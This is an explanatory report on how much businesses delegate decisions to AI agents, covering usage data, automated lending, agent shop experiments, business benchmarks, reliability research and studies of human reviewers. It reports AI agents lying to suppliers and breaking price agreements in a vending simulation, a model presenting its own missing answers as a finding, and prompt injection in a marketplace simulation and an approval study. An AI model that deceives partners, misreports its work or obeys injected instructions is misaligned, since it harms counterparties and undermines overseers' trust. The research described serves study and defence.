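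Neither the main text of the June edition nor the Anthropic Economic Index report of March 2026 gives a figure for how much business use through the API is automated. The March report does describe API workflows as far more likely to be directive than ordinary chats. It also reports that automation in the API data "decreased sharply" between November 2025 and February 2026. The drop may come largely from a change in the mix of uses, since Claude Code had become a large part of the API sample by then and programmers often steer it as it works, so it doesn't necessarily mean that firms took work back from AI.

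These categories also don't match delegation very well. Someone who asks Claude to translate a document hands over a task but hardly any decisions. A feedback loop counts as automated even though a person reads every draft. Conversely, a loan officer who discusses each application with Claude and then always follows its advice would count as augmented.

The June edition also rates, from 1 to 5, how much room Claude had to make its own choices. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. For a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Most of the gap remained when the same model family did the work in both products. A firm could therefore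 end up delegating more because it bought a different tool, without any manager deciding to.

Experience doesn't always lead to more delegation. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give directive instructions, and more likely to work through a task in several rounds. An experienced programmer may let Claude Code edit files without approval but still want to work through a business plan with Claude.

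### A company with more agent hours than human hours

Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Output per person also rose, with the company producing more code, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts.

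Checking has not kept up with what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, and that setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is the span-of-control problem that Tomašev and colleagues raised. The time agents spend waiting gives firms a strong reason to drop approvals.

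Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Few other firms have staff who know the technology as well, or as much reason to use it, so these figures are better evidence of what a willing company can do in six months than of what most companies are doing.

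### How many steps agents take in ordinary businesses

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of companies in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, then kept the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields. The data are self-reported rather than logged, but the respondents were engineers describing how a particular system worked.

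Of the 60 systems for which respondents gave a number, 68% ran at most about ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Research prototypes ran many more steps.

The interviews show how teams keep the runs short. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It does each step by itself but can't change the order or the goal. Other teams let an agent recommend a fix for a live system but had an engineer carry it out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team confined it to a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) with strict automatic checks.

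Developers said they accepted less capable agents in exchange for control because reliability was their biggest problem. Part of the difficulty is that feedback can be slow. Tests can check a coding agent's program within minutes, but the developers of an AI insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

An agent limited to five steps can still make an important decision. It can issue a refund in four, by finding the order, reading the policy, deciding whether to approve the refund and sending the money. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts, and the interviewees were mostly in the Americas, so Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Models have improved a great deal since the survey closed in October 2025, so step limits may well be looser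 by now, especially in coding.

### Consumer lending, where computers already decide

In consumer lending, software makes whole decisions on a large scale. Upstart, an American company, uses models to assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart (2026) reported 574,089 loans worth $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about $7,100 each. It describes more than 90% of its loans as fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart", which amounts to more than 5,000 automated loans a day.

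Automated decision-making is not new. Stock Analysis' *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (UPST)* lists an automated share of between 89% and 92% in each of eight reporting periods. The systems making these decisions are mostly predictive models, so surveys about AI agents would probably miss nearly all of the decisions.

The 90% is a share of loans made, so it leaves out applicants who didn't get one. Upstart's conversion rate ranged from about 12% to 24% over the same periods, which means that most people who asked for a rate never took out a loan. Some turned down the offer, and the model turned down others. Wrong refusals are easier to miss than wrong approvals, because no loan exists to go bad. The phrase "by Upstart" also doesn't make clear what the partner bank does.

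People remain more involved in home loans. According to AllMind AI's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a little over a quarter of Upstart's home loans were fully automated in early 2026. These loans are larger and involve more paperwork, and both factors may keep people in the process.

Mistakes in lending can take years to show. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a corrected quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, forecasts that personal loans made in five quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding very small loans, will earn less than the company targeted at the time. Human loan officers might have done no better, since they also have to guess what the economy will do. But a model's misjudgement affects every loan it approves until somebody changes the model, not just one officer's loans. By June 2026 banks and investors held about $17 billion of loans made through Upstart.

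Upstart is likely near the top of the range because it sells automated lending. A small credit union whose staff read every application has no such figure to publish.

### Trading, where large firms still keep the decision

JPMorgan, Citadel and the other large trading firms in the Financial Times report that 凤凰网 summarised still leave trading decisions to people. A week later, in November 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but their employers seem to agree for now.

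Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes firms from JPMorgan to the hedge fund Balyasny using language models almost everywhere outside trading, including to read news, draft memos and detect fraud. But the firms keep a person involved when a trade puts real money at stake. Most of the AI models in public trading contests lost money, which has given firms little reason to change this practice.

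The contrast with lending is partly due to technology, but the decisions are different too. A lender makes the same small decision half a million times and can compare the results with its forecast. A trade can be very large, and other traders react to it and try to profit from any mistake. A credit model that is slightly wrong costs the lender a little on each loan, whereas a trading agent that is badly wrong could lose a very large sum within hours.

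AI can have a lot of influence on trades even where it is banned from deciding them. In Anthropic's API data, workflows for automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. These workflows included monitoring markets, informing traders of conditions and proposing specific investments. To find out how much the AI decides in practice, a firm would have to record how often its traders reject those proposals.

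## Tests of AI agents doing business tasks

Usage records show what agents do but seldom whether they decided well, because the company keeping the records rarely learns how the job turned out. Researchers can test how well an agent decides by giving it a job with a measurable result, such as running a shop that makes or loses money.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, its best model at the time, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods. The agent, named Claudius, decided what to stock, found wholesalers, set prices and dealt with customers. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its tools included web search, notes and the office's Slack messaging system. The agent was told to make a profit and warned that it would go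 bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop, whose value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It sold tungsten cubes, which employees had requested as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also told some customers to send payment to an account that didn't exist, and one night it insisted that it was a human wearing a blue blazer.

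Claudius also passed up a profitable sale. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A firm that reviews its agent's actions for errors would miss this mistake, because the agent didn't act on the offer.

In phase two, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the partners moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave it better records of customers and stock, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to other cities and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic thought the required checks had helped most, but IntuitionLabs points out that the partners made the changes together, so nobody can separate the effect of the checks from that of the better model.

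The partners also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Seymour approved requests to go easy on a customer about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite Seymour's management. Both agents ran on Claude, and Anthropic believes that training a model to be helpful makes it too generous for business. If so, a second copy of the model is a poor check on the first because it has the same tendency.

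In one of phase two's stranger failures, Claudius was ready to agree to a fixed price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told it that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Most human shopkeepers don't know about that law either, but few would agree to such a deal.

By June 2026 the shop had become uneventful. Fortune (2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, on the year-old experiment: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has an interest in the claim, since his company aims to build organisations that run without people. An office snack shop also gives even a very good manager little room to do better. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of full shops and cafés, where they hire staff, manage supplies and have passed government labour inspections.

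### A simulated year of vending machines

The shop's result could have been luck, and nobody can rerun the month to check. Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs published a few months before the shop opened, can test many models under the same conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current version in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its headline score is its average across five runs. The agent must manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, while some suppliers try to cheat it and some deliveries arrive late. Each run has a starting balance of $500, a daily fee of $2 and between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules.

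Early models failed over long runs. In the first version of the benchmark, in 2025, one Claude model concluded that its business had closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. More recent models get through the year and make money. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the second version in November 2025 with an average balance of about $5,500. In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on the same street, and Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is a large increase, though the competition makes the score hard to compare with earlier ones. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the solo version could earn far more, about $63,000.

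Opus 5 earned some of that money dishonestly. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercut them. Opus 5 signed price agreements while secretly charging less, broke 11 of them, and lied to its suppliers. A real firm would be in legal trouble if its agent fixed prices with competitors, even if the agent never kept the deal. The benchmark rewards this behaviour because it scores only the bank balance, which is an example of the imperfect-target problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe. More capable agents make the problem worse because they are better at finding profitable ways to misbehave.

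### Agents on both sides of the sale

Claudius dealt with people, but in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation built by Microsoft and Arizona State University, agents do both the buying and the selling (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The simulation has 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, talks to their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers invented every customer's needs and every business's prices, so they could calculate the best possible purchase and measure how far each agent fell short.

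The best models came close to the optimum when the search tool returned exactly the right businesses. They did much worse when they had to search for themselves and choose among more options. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A company that lets such an agent buy its supplies could overpay even if no supplier deceives it.

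Some of the simulated sellers cheated, using fake credentials, invented reviews and hidden instructions to the buyer's agent (prompt injection). InfoQ's headline, *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025), is a little unfair because the models varied enormously. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, while GPT-4o and some small open models sent all of their payments to the cheats. These models are now old. The first-proposal problem deserves a retest more than the cheating does, because even the models that spotted the cheats had it.

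### Work that a firm actually needs done

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more realistic test, based on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the AI's work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

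Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the jobs. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing, which an inattentive manager could have published.

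In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

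The test somewhat understates progress because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time, and now partly automates that work. The test also covers only one small research organisation, and the people running it know exactly what they want from each task, unlike most managers who write instructions for an agent.

AutomationBench's tasks are closer to the clerical decisions that firms delegate. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that each task creates a small simulated company, with customer records, emails and support cases, and gives the agent a request that an operations employee might receive. The test grades only the resulting data, so an agent that writes "refund issued" without issuing the refund gets no credit. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4%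 and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Zapier sells automation software, so it would benefit little from understating agents' abilities.

AI agents do worse on longer projects. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, released AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work spread over thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The model cost more than $31 per task, about 800 times as much as the cheapest one.

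But scores on this sort of work can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

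### Accuracy and reliability

All of these scores are averages, and a firm usually also cares whether an agent's errors are predictable. Suppose two refund agents are each right 80% of the time. Agent A handles every ordinary refund correctly but gets every Christmas return wrong, and Christmas returns make up a fifth of the cases. Agent B's errors follow no pattern. The shop can avoid A's errors by sending Christmas returns to staff, but to catch B's it has to check every refund.

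In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured this difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general office and research tasks, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the other 26. They ran every task five times, then again with reworded requests, with tools made to fail, and with data in a different format.

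They measured consistency by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeeded. A task that an agent always gets right or always gets wrong scores 1. A task it gets right four times in five scores 0.36, and three times in five 0.04. Agent A would therefore score 1 and agent B about 0.36, although they are equally accurate. A perfect consistency score is not always good, since agent A gets one while treating every Christmas customer wrongly.

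Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach the same task in more ways. Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most models handled broken tools and rearranged data well but were less robust when the researchers reworded the request. For example, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same result, but with some models they didn't always. This is a problem in customer service, where customers word their requests in different ways.

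Predictability depends on whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that tasks they rate at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. But an agent that gave 80% for every refund and got 80 out of 100 right would be well calibrated without showing which 20 to check. The researchers therefore also measured whether an agent was more confident on the tasks it got right. This had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. A firm that gives an agent conditional autonomy and tells it to pass doubtful cases to staff relies on this ability.

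The researchers defined safety narrowly, as how often and how badly an agent broke rules. They left it out of the overall score because they thought an average would hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the breaches were minor. Across all the models, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study has limits that matter to firms. The customer service results come from 26 tasks, another AI model judged the breaches, and Rabanser and colleagues tested one set of tools and instructions per benchmark. A company that builds careful checks around its agent may do better. The newest models in the study are at least a generation behind those on sale in December 2026.

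Later figures suggest that the gap between average and consistent performance hasn't closed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions in a test of financial and spreadsheet analysis on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy, which matters more to an analyst who asks only once, could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it gets each of them right four times out of five.

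### How small errors accumulate

Most business tasks take several steps, and a common worry is that agents' small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over 100 steps, that is about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step and about 90% at 99.9%.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
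|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that takes ten times as many steps needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to have the same chance of finishing without a mistake. This helps explain why the companies Pan and colleagues surveyed limited so many of their agents to fewer than five steps.

But the table doesn't describe Vending-Bench well. With 3,000 messages and 99% reliability per message, the chance of a perfect year would be less than one in ten trillion, yet models still finish the year with a profit because a year can be profitable despite mistakes. An agent that pays too much for crisps in March loses a few dollars and can find another supplier in April.

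Agents also fix mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Checking this well has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors, and it may be cheaper, as with the price checks that the partners forced on Claudius. Agents did well with broken tools in the Princeton tests for a similar reason, since an agent can try again when a tool returns an error message.

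An agent can correct a mistake only if it has some sign that something went wrong. It gets no error message when it overlooks the Christmas returns promise, and it can't easily take back a payment it has sent to a fraudster. Asking the agent to review its own work helps less than the arithmetic suggests if it misreads the policy the same way twice, and the models in Epoch's test judged their own output poorly.

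The table also assumes that errors are independent, so when errors cluster it overstates how many jobs go wrong, though the ones that do may go very wrong. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and gets 99% of the 10,000 steps right. If the 100 errors fall at random, about 63 of the jobs contain at least one. If the agent instead misunderstands one job at the start and gets all of its steps wrong, the other 99 jobs have no errors.

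Clustered errors are a problem when they all affect one type of customer. A shop can absorb a random error in one of every hundred refunds and apologise. But if that 1% is every late Christmas return, the shop breaks its promise to every customer who was told they could return gifts late, and running the agent again gives the same wrong answer.

### Which faults have shrunk

Agents' tendency to lose track over long periods has probably declined the most. An earlier model tried to involve the FBI, and its successors now finish a simulated year with a profit. They still fail at long office projects, but for a different reason. The Decoder reports that weaker models in AA-Briefcase missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements and missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. The Christmas promise is that sort of detail, since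 it might be in a marketing email that nobody attached to the returns policy.

Models now invent fewer facts than Claudius did, and would probably not direct customers to an imaginary account. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, argues in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. When he asked it to launch a business that would make $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. It showed much more initiative than Claudius did with the soft drink, although no one has yet shown that the newsletter makes money. GPT-6 Astra's false finding about the missing answers is arguably a newer form of invention, in which the numbers are real but the explanation is wrong.

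Customers can still persuade agents to break rules, though less easily than before. The best evidence is the drop in rule-breaking on τ-bench, which includes customers who try to get past the airline's policy. It is harder to judge whether agents have become less generous. Claudius gave fewer discounts in phase two but more refunds and credits, so part of the improvement was only a change in how it gave money away. Lying to win appears to have increased. Opus 5 broke more agreements than the other two models in its contest and made the most money.

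### How far a test predicts a firm's decisions

Project Vend was harder than ordinary business in one way, because its customers enjoyed tricking the AI shopkeeper, but it was easier in most others. The stock fitted in a lunchroom, the worst loss was a few hundred dollars, and people from Andon Labs were there to help. No human ran a matching shop for comparison, so the early losses don't prove that the AI did worse than a person would have.

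Benchmarks need an answer key, so they favour decisions with a right answer, such as the amount of a refund, over decisions such as whether to keep a supplier who is late but cheap. The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Epoch AI notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work by bankers, consultants and lawyers, used language models to make its tasks harder, which may have made them less like normal work. A low score on such a test may not predict how well an agent does a routine job, just as a high score on an easy test may not predict how well it handles a difficult customer.

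A firm can also design the work around the agent, which benchmarks rarely allow. An agent that completes half of AutomationBench's tasks could still be useful if the firm gives it only the tasks it does well and sends the rest to staff, but the firm needs to know in advance which tasks those are. An average score doesn't show this, and the Princeton results on confidence suggest that asking the agent won't always help either. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, but not an acceptable autonomous system.

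The best test of an agent is therefore probably the firm's own work. Petersson advises every large company to build a shadow copy of itself, run by AI, and see how close it comes to the original. A shop could do this cheaply for refunds by having both the agent and staff decide each case, then comparing their answers before any customer sees the agent's. Staff make mistakes too, so the shop would have to investigate disagreements instead of assuming the staff were right. Customers don't deal with the agent in a shadow test and so can't haggle with it, which means the test would not have revealed the problem with the tungsten cubes.

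## Studies of people who check AI decisions

Human sign-off protects a firm only if the reviewer notices when the AI system is wrong. Reviewers often don't, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a related problem called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own view. Sign-off usually happens in that order, because the reviewer starts by reading the agent's proposal.

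### Approving what an agent wants to do

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

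Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

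People shown a short description, similar to many real approval prompts, let through more than half of the forbidden actions. They let through far fewer when given more information. Rearranging the same information may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen, that improvement could be due to chance.

The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, so a trained employee who knows the business might do better. But half of the requests in the experiment were bad, whereas a firm's reviewer might see one bad request in fifty, and people who rarely find anything wrong probably check less carefully.

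Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, people described becoming less careful after the AI had been right several times. One became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

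Better displays don't always fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reading approval prompts. Both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, regard this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of asking for confirmation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that poor review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, as many experienced Claude Code users do. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was agreeing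 to. These are reports of trouble, so they can't show how often approval works.

### When a better machine makes people try less

A reviewer may also stop checking for sensible reasons. Athey, Bryan and Gans modeled this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), before today's agents existed. They examined whether a firm should give the final say to an employee or to an AI system when the employee can choose how hard to work.

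Suppose a shop needs a coat supplier. The best one is worth £100,000 to the shop. The employee who does the buying prefers one worth £80,000 to the shop, perhaps because it's nearer home. The buyer gets half as much personal benefit from the shop's best supplier as from their own favourite. Without any research, the shop is better off buying nothing.

The model then has four steps:

1. The shop gives the final say to the buyer or to the AI.
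2. The buyer decides how much research to do. More research makes success more likely, but each extra bit costs the buyer more effort than the last.
3. The AI does its own research for free. It either finds the shop's best supplier or finds nothing. Whoever lacks the final say reports what they found.
4. Whoever has the final say picks a supplier, relying on the other's suggestion only if they found nothing themselves.

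The buyer does less research with an AI than without one, whether the AI or the buyer is in charge. If the AI is in charge, the buyer's research matters only when the AI finds nothing. Research always matters when the buyer is in charge, but the AI's suggestion is a tolerable fallback.

With the simplest version of the model's effort costs, a buyer working without AI always finds their favourite, and the shop earns £80,000. If the shop adds a free AI that succeeds 60% of the time and gives it the final say, the buyer's chance of success drops to 40%. The shop then earns £72,800 on average, with £60,000 from the AI's finds and £12,800 from the buyer's. If the buyer has the final say instead, their chance of success drops only to 70%, and the shop earns £74,000 on average. The shop earns less with the AI in both cases, but it loses less when the buyer has the final say.

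If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the result reverses, and the shop earns £90,800 with the AI in charge and £84,500 with the buyer in charge. In this example, the shop is better off having an AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

A small improvement in the AI can therefore lower the shop's earnings. If the buyer is in charge and the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 40%, earnings fall from £76,500 to £72,000, because the buyer's loss of effort outweighs the AI's improvement. A firm could therefore rationally choose not to use a better AI. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the employee dislikes so much that they do the research to avoid them.

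The AI in the model either finds the right answer or reports that it found nothing. A real agent may confidently recommend the wrong supplier, so an inattentive buyer would do more harm than in the model. The model also doesn't let the shop pay the buyer for good results, though a bonus for choosing well would remove some of the problem.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea on 181 professional recruiters, using predictive models from before the current generation of AI. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's real maths score. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or almost always.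 Those with an AI knew how accurate it was, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it about 74% of the time and spent about 19 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% accurate AI followed it only 53% of the time and spent about 30 seconds. The extra attention had little effect on how often they were right. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the worse one, and the one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI had a larger, borderline significant lead on a ten-point score that also counted how confident they were. The experiment is good evidence that people pay more attention when they trust the AI less, but weak evidence that this leads to better decisions.

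Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the better AI would have scored 85% on its own. Recruiters overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications. For their accuracy to fall to 74%, roughly 18 of those changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 8 fixed a mistake. Collins would take people out of simple predictions like this one. He also doubts that the gap between the two AIs would replicate, partly because Dell'Acqua's instructions praised them in slightly different words.

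Recruiters with the almost perfect AI overruled it about 15% of the time, even though Dell'Acqua had told them it was right in more than 99% of cases. So people can ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice, and a firm that adds human sign-off may see both errors.

### People and AI together, on average

Two large reviews show which of these problems tends to have the larger effect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like human sign-off.

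The differences here are in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one of those experiments, for example, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

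Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI again helped people, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the review can't show that splitting the work was the cause. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

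This is bad news for firms that add a reviewer to an AI system that is already better than the reviewer. But average performance doesn't show how well reviewers stop rare disasters, which is one of the main reasons for requiring sign-off. A reviewer who makes slightly worse decisions on ten small refunds but blocks one £1 million payment to a fraudster is worth their salary. Few experiments include a case like this.

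### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best evidence from real workplaces also predates current AI. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for simple service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The data covered about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

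Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, which mattered to these firms because half of the workers left within about three months. Some managers overruled the test much more than others, for example by hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green was available, and their hires left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in overruling was associated with 6% to 7% shorter job stays.

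Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in return for better work, but data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign of this. In cases where a manager hired a red applicant first and a green or yellow one from the same pool later, the green applicants stayed 14% longer than the red ones and the yellow applicants 12% longer. The managers' private judgement therefore seems to have been of little use.

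The study didn't randomly assign managers, and its data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like someone who had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants. They suggest firms could limit how often managers make exceptions, but warn that this could demoralise managers and prevent the good ones from using what they know. They also think managers' judgement may be worth more in complex jobs.

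Reviewers probably help when they have relevant information that the AI system lacks, and do harm when they don't. For example, an employee who remembers a Christmas promise to a customer should overrule the AI refund agent, but a manager probably shouldn't overrule a hiring test just because they like an applicant's hobbies.

### Work gets cheaper, but checking doesn't

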